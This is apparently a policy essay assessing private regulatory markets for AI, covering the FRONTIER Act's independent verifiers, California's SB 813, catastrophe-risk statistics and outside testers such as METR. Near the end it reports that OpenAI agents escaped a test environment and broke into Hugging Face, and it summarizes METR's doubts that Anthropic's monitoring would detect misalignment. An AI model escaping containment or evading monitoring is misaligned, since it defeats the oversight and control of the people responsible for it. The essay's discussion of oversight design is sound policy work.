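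The model also compares private regulators with a government regulator that is equally good at detecting unsafe behavior. The government regulator deters more of this behavior, but it also slows companies down when society would prefer them to take risks. Bova and colleagues count this in favor of private regulators, but find that such overregulation hardly matters if an accident would do enough harm to outsiders. Direct regulation therefore seems better in the model for catastrophic risks, unless private regulators are better at detection. Hadfield and Clark expect that they would be, but the model can't be used to test this because it assumes equal skill.

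The model also leaves out the main worry about independence, which is that companies will shop around for a lenient regulator, because it matches companies with regulators. Bova and colleagues expect that in a real market, companies would pay more to regulators they thought would judge them favorably. A vigilant incentive also works only if government can find violations that the regulator missed, so government would have to do its own monitoring.

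### Competition with many clients and with few

Clark and Hadfield's two more hopeful cases both concern competition. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, a manufacturer hires one private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States all use the report. The regulators also check the auditors, partly by watching them at work. Clark and Hadfield reported that the program grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018. They thought an auditor would find it harder to capture five governments than one, and would have more to lose if caught cheating.

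The program has continued to grow. Japan's device regulator described it at a workshop in March 2026 (Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*), where the US Food and Drug Administration reported 7,646 active sites. The older figures probably also count sites rather than manufacturers, since the program's own tally of sites begins with almost identical numbers. Fifteen organizations can now perform the audits, up from 14 in 2018, so each has about 500 sites on average.

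Much of the demand for the program probably comes from a legal requirement. The consultancy Emergo by UL (2025) notes that the program is compulsory only for manufacturers that want a Canadian device license. This supports Clark and Hadfield's claim that a mandate can create a market for private oversight. In a 2024 Japanese survey presented by Ishibashi, 85% of organizations said the program had reduced their on-site audits, and 67.5% saw a cost benefit.

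These figures show that the program is popular and convenient, but not that it has made devices safer. The program also doesn't test the most ambitious part of the proposal, which is that private AI regulators would compete to invent the rules. Its auditors compete to apply standards that governments set, and they work through a public manual of tasks.

Legal services in England and Wales come closer to a regulatory market. Under a 2007 law, an independent board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers and can intervene if they fail to meet objectives set by Parliament. By 2019 there were nine approved regulators, but Clark and Hadfield found little innovation in how they regulated. Most had grown out of the old professional bodies, each tied to a professional title such as solicitor or barrister. A solicitor who wanted a barrister's regulator had to retrain as a barrister, so hardly anyone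 switched. Law firms could switch more easily, but they made up only about 10% of the market.

Clark and Hadfield conclude that companies must be able to switch regulators easily. This should be simpler to arrange for AI companies because they have no professional titles to lose by switching. But industrial plants in Gujarat could switch auditors easily, and the result was cheap and often false reports.

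A regulator's independence also depends on how many clients it has. Suppose an industry has 1,000 companies and between five and ten regulators, the numbers Clark and Hadfield use. Each regulator has 100 to 200 clients on average, so it can be strict with one of them and risk losing at most 1% of its business. Now suppose there are six frontier developers and three regulators. Each regulator has two clients, and losing one would halve its business. A developer could put a lot of pressure on its regulator just by mentioning that it was talking to another one.

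Hadfield and Clark accept that an industry with only two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market for regulators. Their remedies include antitrust law and limits on market share, but neither creates more clients. With six developers of similar size, a one-third limit would leave each regulator with about two clients and heavily dependent on both. A regulator could become less dependent by also serving companies that use AI in medicine or banking, though it would need different skills. A large market doesn't guarantee competition either. In 2019, ten approved rating agencies had a huge number of bonds to rate, but Moody's and S&P still dominated.

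### Measuring catastrophes that haven't happened

Counting accidents may work for self-driving cars, but it doesn't work for rare catastrophes, because an industry can be lucky for a long time.

Suppose every frontier developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 300 firm-years without one (a firm-year is one company operating for one year) is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Government would therefore need about 300 firm-years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly risk was below 1%. That would take 50 years with six developers, but less than four months with 1,000.

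Even this is too optimistic, because fifty years of data would only show that the industry as a whole was safe enough, while the government has to judge each regulator separately. For a regulator with two clients, that would take 150 years. A 1% annual risk per developer is also far too high, since six developers would together have almost a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. Showing that the risk was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 firm-years. Developers also keep releasing new models, and a good record with old models is weak evidence about new ones.

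Government would have to rely on tests and expert judgment instead. It could measure how often skilled attackers get past a model's safeguards, or ask specialists whether a regulator's methods are sound. This evidence is useful, but someone still has to judge what it implies about the chance of a real disaster. In Hadfield and Clark's bioweapon example, the expert group that grants the licenses makes that judgment.

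Government could also test a regulator directly by secretly giving it a model with a known weakness and seeing whether the regulator finds it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which an employer changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. If a regulator found all 20 planted weaknesses, government could be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of weaknesses like those. Such testing might take months instead of decades. But officials can only plant the kinds of weakness they already know about, and a new model may have others. Bova and colleagues also worry that government might learn too late whether a regulatory market was working.

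Officials would need the skill to design tests, repeat some of the regulators' work and recognize when a test had become outdated. The saving Hadfield and Clark expect from watching regulators instead of companies is large with ten regulators and 1,000 companies, but much smaller with three regulators and six developers.

At a workshop in Toronto in April 2024, 33 experts discussed how to put the idea into practice. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, they concluded that governments need clearer goals for safe AI, more technical expertise and quicker procedures. The market would also need a licensing system, clear guidance and some form of insurance. The institute is not neutral, since Hadfield was its first director and spoke at the workshop, and its summary covers how to make the model work, but not whether it can.

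The most useful recommendation is to start with pilot projects that test the approach and improve licensing and evaluation methods. As a sign of progress, the Schwartz Reisman Institute cites the Canadian phone company TELUS, which worked with an outside testing firm, Armilla AI, to evaluate a customer service chatbot. A pilot with products like this could test independence fairly well. Officials could let some companies choose their regulators, assign regulators to others at random, and then retest the products to see whether the chosen or the assigned regulators had been more honest. The pilot would show much less about whether anyone can judge the risk of a catastrophe.

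## What laws and assurance organizations have taken from the idea

Among recent US measures, a bill called the FRONTIER Act comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. It would make the largest AI developers hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). California already has a law on IVOs, but it doesn't require companies to use them.

### California's optional verifiers

California's SB 813 began much like Ball's proposal, in which certification protects a company from lawsuits. An early analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes a version that would have given civil immunity for harms caused by any AI model or application that a private body had certified. The state's Attorney General would have chosen those bodies.

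A Senate committee stopped the bill from advancing in May 2025, and its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, amended it the following January. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source and describes a new state commission on AI safety standards. Legislators later removed the commission as well. The final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6, and the governor signed it on September 9, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

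The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organizations (IVOs) and how they can lose that status. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may charge a market rate to the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

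The law omits the immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This protection is weaker than even Ball's fallback option, under which a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

Hadfield and Clark relied on guaranteed customers to attract investors to private regulators. California's law doesn't guarantee any customers, and it gives companies little reason to volunteer for audits. The law would matter more if the state later made audits compulsory, since it would already have a list of approved auditors.

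The law also sets no safety outcome. The agency will decide what makes an auditor competent, with advice from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those groups somewhat resemble the standards committees that Hadfield and Clark wanted to replace, although a public agency has the final say.

### Two kinds of check in the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill grew out of *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft that Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft proposed blocking certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Institute for Law & AI advised Congress not to pass the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with a narrower block and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent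 first step".

Obernolte and Trahan revised the AI safety parts for seven weeks and introduced them on July 23, 2026, as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The outside checks depend on the size of the company and its affiliates over the previous three years.

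| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly audit and IVO assessment |

A company is covered only if it meets both financial thresholds. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on AI but had almost no sales would face neither check, however dangerous its models were.

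Each large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and in the yearly audit a third party examines whether the developer has followed it. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. A developer could pass with fairly weak safeguards if it had promised nothing better, so the strength of the safeguards would depend heavily on the minimum requirements that the Commerce Department set for the plans.

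The IVO assessment goes further, because the IVO must judge whether the safeguards are good enough. It would examine a very large developer's plan, management, monitoring and response to risks, including those from models the developer uses only internally. The IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer could not get an unwelcome finding softened before officials saw it.

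After each report, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether those steps are enough. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. Within 30 days of receiving a regular report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

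An IVO would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which could impose requirements and collect fines. The bill doesn't directly require a developer to adopt an IVO's recommendations, although regulations could make some corrections mandatory. A developer that refused to hire an IVO or give it access could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use.

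### What counts as safe enough

The bill follows Hadfield and Clark closely in having Congress set the required outcome itself. Developers would have to reduce a model's catastrophic risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

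This outcome is a very loose principle, and it allows more danger from more useful models. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so its expected harm is $100 billion a year. The model passes if it brings $200 billion a year in benefits, but the same risk is unacceptable if it brings $50 billion.

Someone also has to estimate the 1% and decide how many dollars of benefit justify a given chance of mass death. License applicants would propose the measurements, and a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would approve or reject them. Weighing deaths against economic benefits is the kind of political choice Hadfield and Clark did not want to leave to private bodies. The Under Secretary could narrow the choice by regulation, but the bill doesn't require a numerical limit.

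### How an IVO would keep or lose its license

The Under Secretary can license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate. The plan covers its methods, staff, subcontractors, procedure for correcting faults and way of keeping up with new models. Panels of experts on particular dangers would advise on licenses, much like the expert group in Hadfield and Clark's bioweapon example.

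The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's license if its plan proves misleading, its methods become obsolete, or it loses its independence. The IVO must also lose its license if models it verified turn out not to be acceptably safe, unless it shows that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

This rule works much like Bova and colleagues' "vigilant" incentive. An IVO that quietly approves a bad model risks its whole business. IVOs also have a reason to report every weakness they can think of, in case one later causes trouble. Long lists of minor faults would be a nuisance, but probably less harmful than lenient reports.

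The threat still depends on the government finding the faults. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to check earlier findings, which could serve the same purpose as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The bill does not specify whether a different IVO would have to carry out that assessment.

Its rules on payment are less complete. The developer picks its IVO from those with a license, but unlike the section on yearly audits, the section on IVOs doesn't settle who pays or ban fees that depend on the result. Regulations on conflicts of interest would have to address both points. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, an IVO might get most of its income from one or two of them, which would make "independence from the artificial intelligence industry" hard to demonstrate.

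Victims of a catastrophe could rarely sue an IVO. A licensed IVO would be immune unless the victim proved by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There would be no exception for property damage. Developers would not get this immunity. An IVO that carelessly approved a dangerous model would therefore risk only its license, an arrangement Weil objects to.

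The table compares both checks, and California's law, with the original proposal.

| | Hadfield and Clark | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the outcome | Government | Nobody; the agency sets criteria for auditors | The developer, within federal minimum requirements | Congress, as a broad principle |
| Must companies hire a verifier? | Yes | No | Yes, if large | Yes, if very large |
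| Who licenses it | Government | A state agency | Nobody | The Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who chooses and pays it | The company | The company chooses and may pay | The company | The company chooses; payment is left open |
| What it loses by failing | Its license | Its state designation | Possibly future clients | Its license |

### Models below the threshold

The computing threshold may exclude many important models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so Kaplan's totals may not match the bill's exactly. If they do, most of the 2026 Claude models would not be frontier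 models under the bill.

Anthropic could still face assessments because of a single larger model, and an IVO would then look at how the company manages risk in general. But the duty to publish a safety report when releasing a model and the Secretary's emergency power to suspend one apply only to models above the threshold. A company that kept all its models below 10^26 operations would avoid all the bill's requirements.

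The Under Secretary can raise the threshold by regulation but cannot lower it. This is odd because the bill also tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which reduce the computing needed to train equally capable models. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today, and the amount needed halves every year. In two years, an equally dangerous model would take 5 × 10^25 operations, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

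### Support for the bill and the dispute over state laws

The revised bill won over some critics of the draft. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but said it had flaws to fix. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, liked that IVOs could adapt as the technology changed. A sponsor collected these quotations to promote the bill, so they are weak evidence of how widely people support it.

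OpenAI supports parts of the idea. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, endorsed independent audits at a meeting with lawmakers in September 2026. This was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

State laws remain a point of dispute. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. That could affect Illinois, where, as the Washington Examiner reported, lawmakers passed a transparency and accountability bill for the largest models (SB 315) in May 2026. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether laws already in force would be affected. California's SB 813 would probably survive, because it requires nothing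 of developers.

The bill would block state laws as soon as it was enacted, but the federal checks would take time to begin. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its license. The first report could come six months later. Even if licensing took no time, two years could pass between the bill's enactment and the first IVO report. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready.

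LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act's referral to two House committees on July 23 and no later action. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, pressed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing AI systems. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

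### Auditors without licenses

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know what the standards require. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, government would set the goal first.

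Anthropic has also circulated its own bill in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to be licensed, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's October 2026 article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model first and defend the decision in court later. Anthropic's bill is poor evidence of what Clark, a co-founder of the company, now thinks about licensing.

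Without licenses, more organizations could start work quickly, which is useful while so few people know how to test frontier models. But government would lose its main way of punishing a careless evaluator.

### Advocates and testers

Fathom and AVERI have helped shape these laws, while METR and Apollo Research test AI models. Passing a law to create a market for verifiers doesn't produce people who can do the testing, so growth at Fathom and AVERI doesn't indicate growth at METR and Apollo Research.

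Fathom is the clearest link between these laws and Hadfield and Clark, since Hadfield advises it and SB 813 originated with it. Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes, which is very close to Hadfield and Clark's original argument.

Recent accidents probably helped the federal bill at least as much. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The sponsors' announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes cosponsor Erin Houchin, who cited an escape of this kind that same week as a reason to act. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said the events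 of the past few weeks had strengthened the case for federal third-party evaluation.

METR and Apollo Research were testing models before any of these measures existed. Developers decide how much access to give them, and no license depends on their conclusions. METR's October 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report shows what such a group can do. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment (pursuit of aims that people did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

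METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version and that made the company's monitoring look weaker. Anthropic shared these voluntarily, but under the FRONTIER Act an IVO could demand any material it reasonably needed, and government would receive the IVO's conclusions directly.

METR's verdict would be awkward for an IVO to give, because an IVO has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't very capable, its judgment could become wrong as soon as the developer trains a more capable one. The bill's seven-day rule for supplemental reports would help only if the IVO noticed the change in time.
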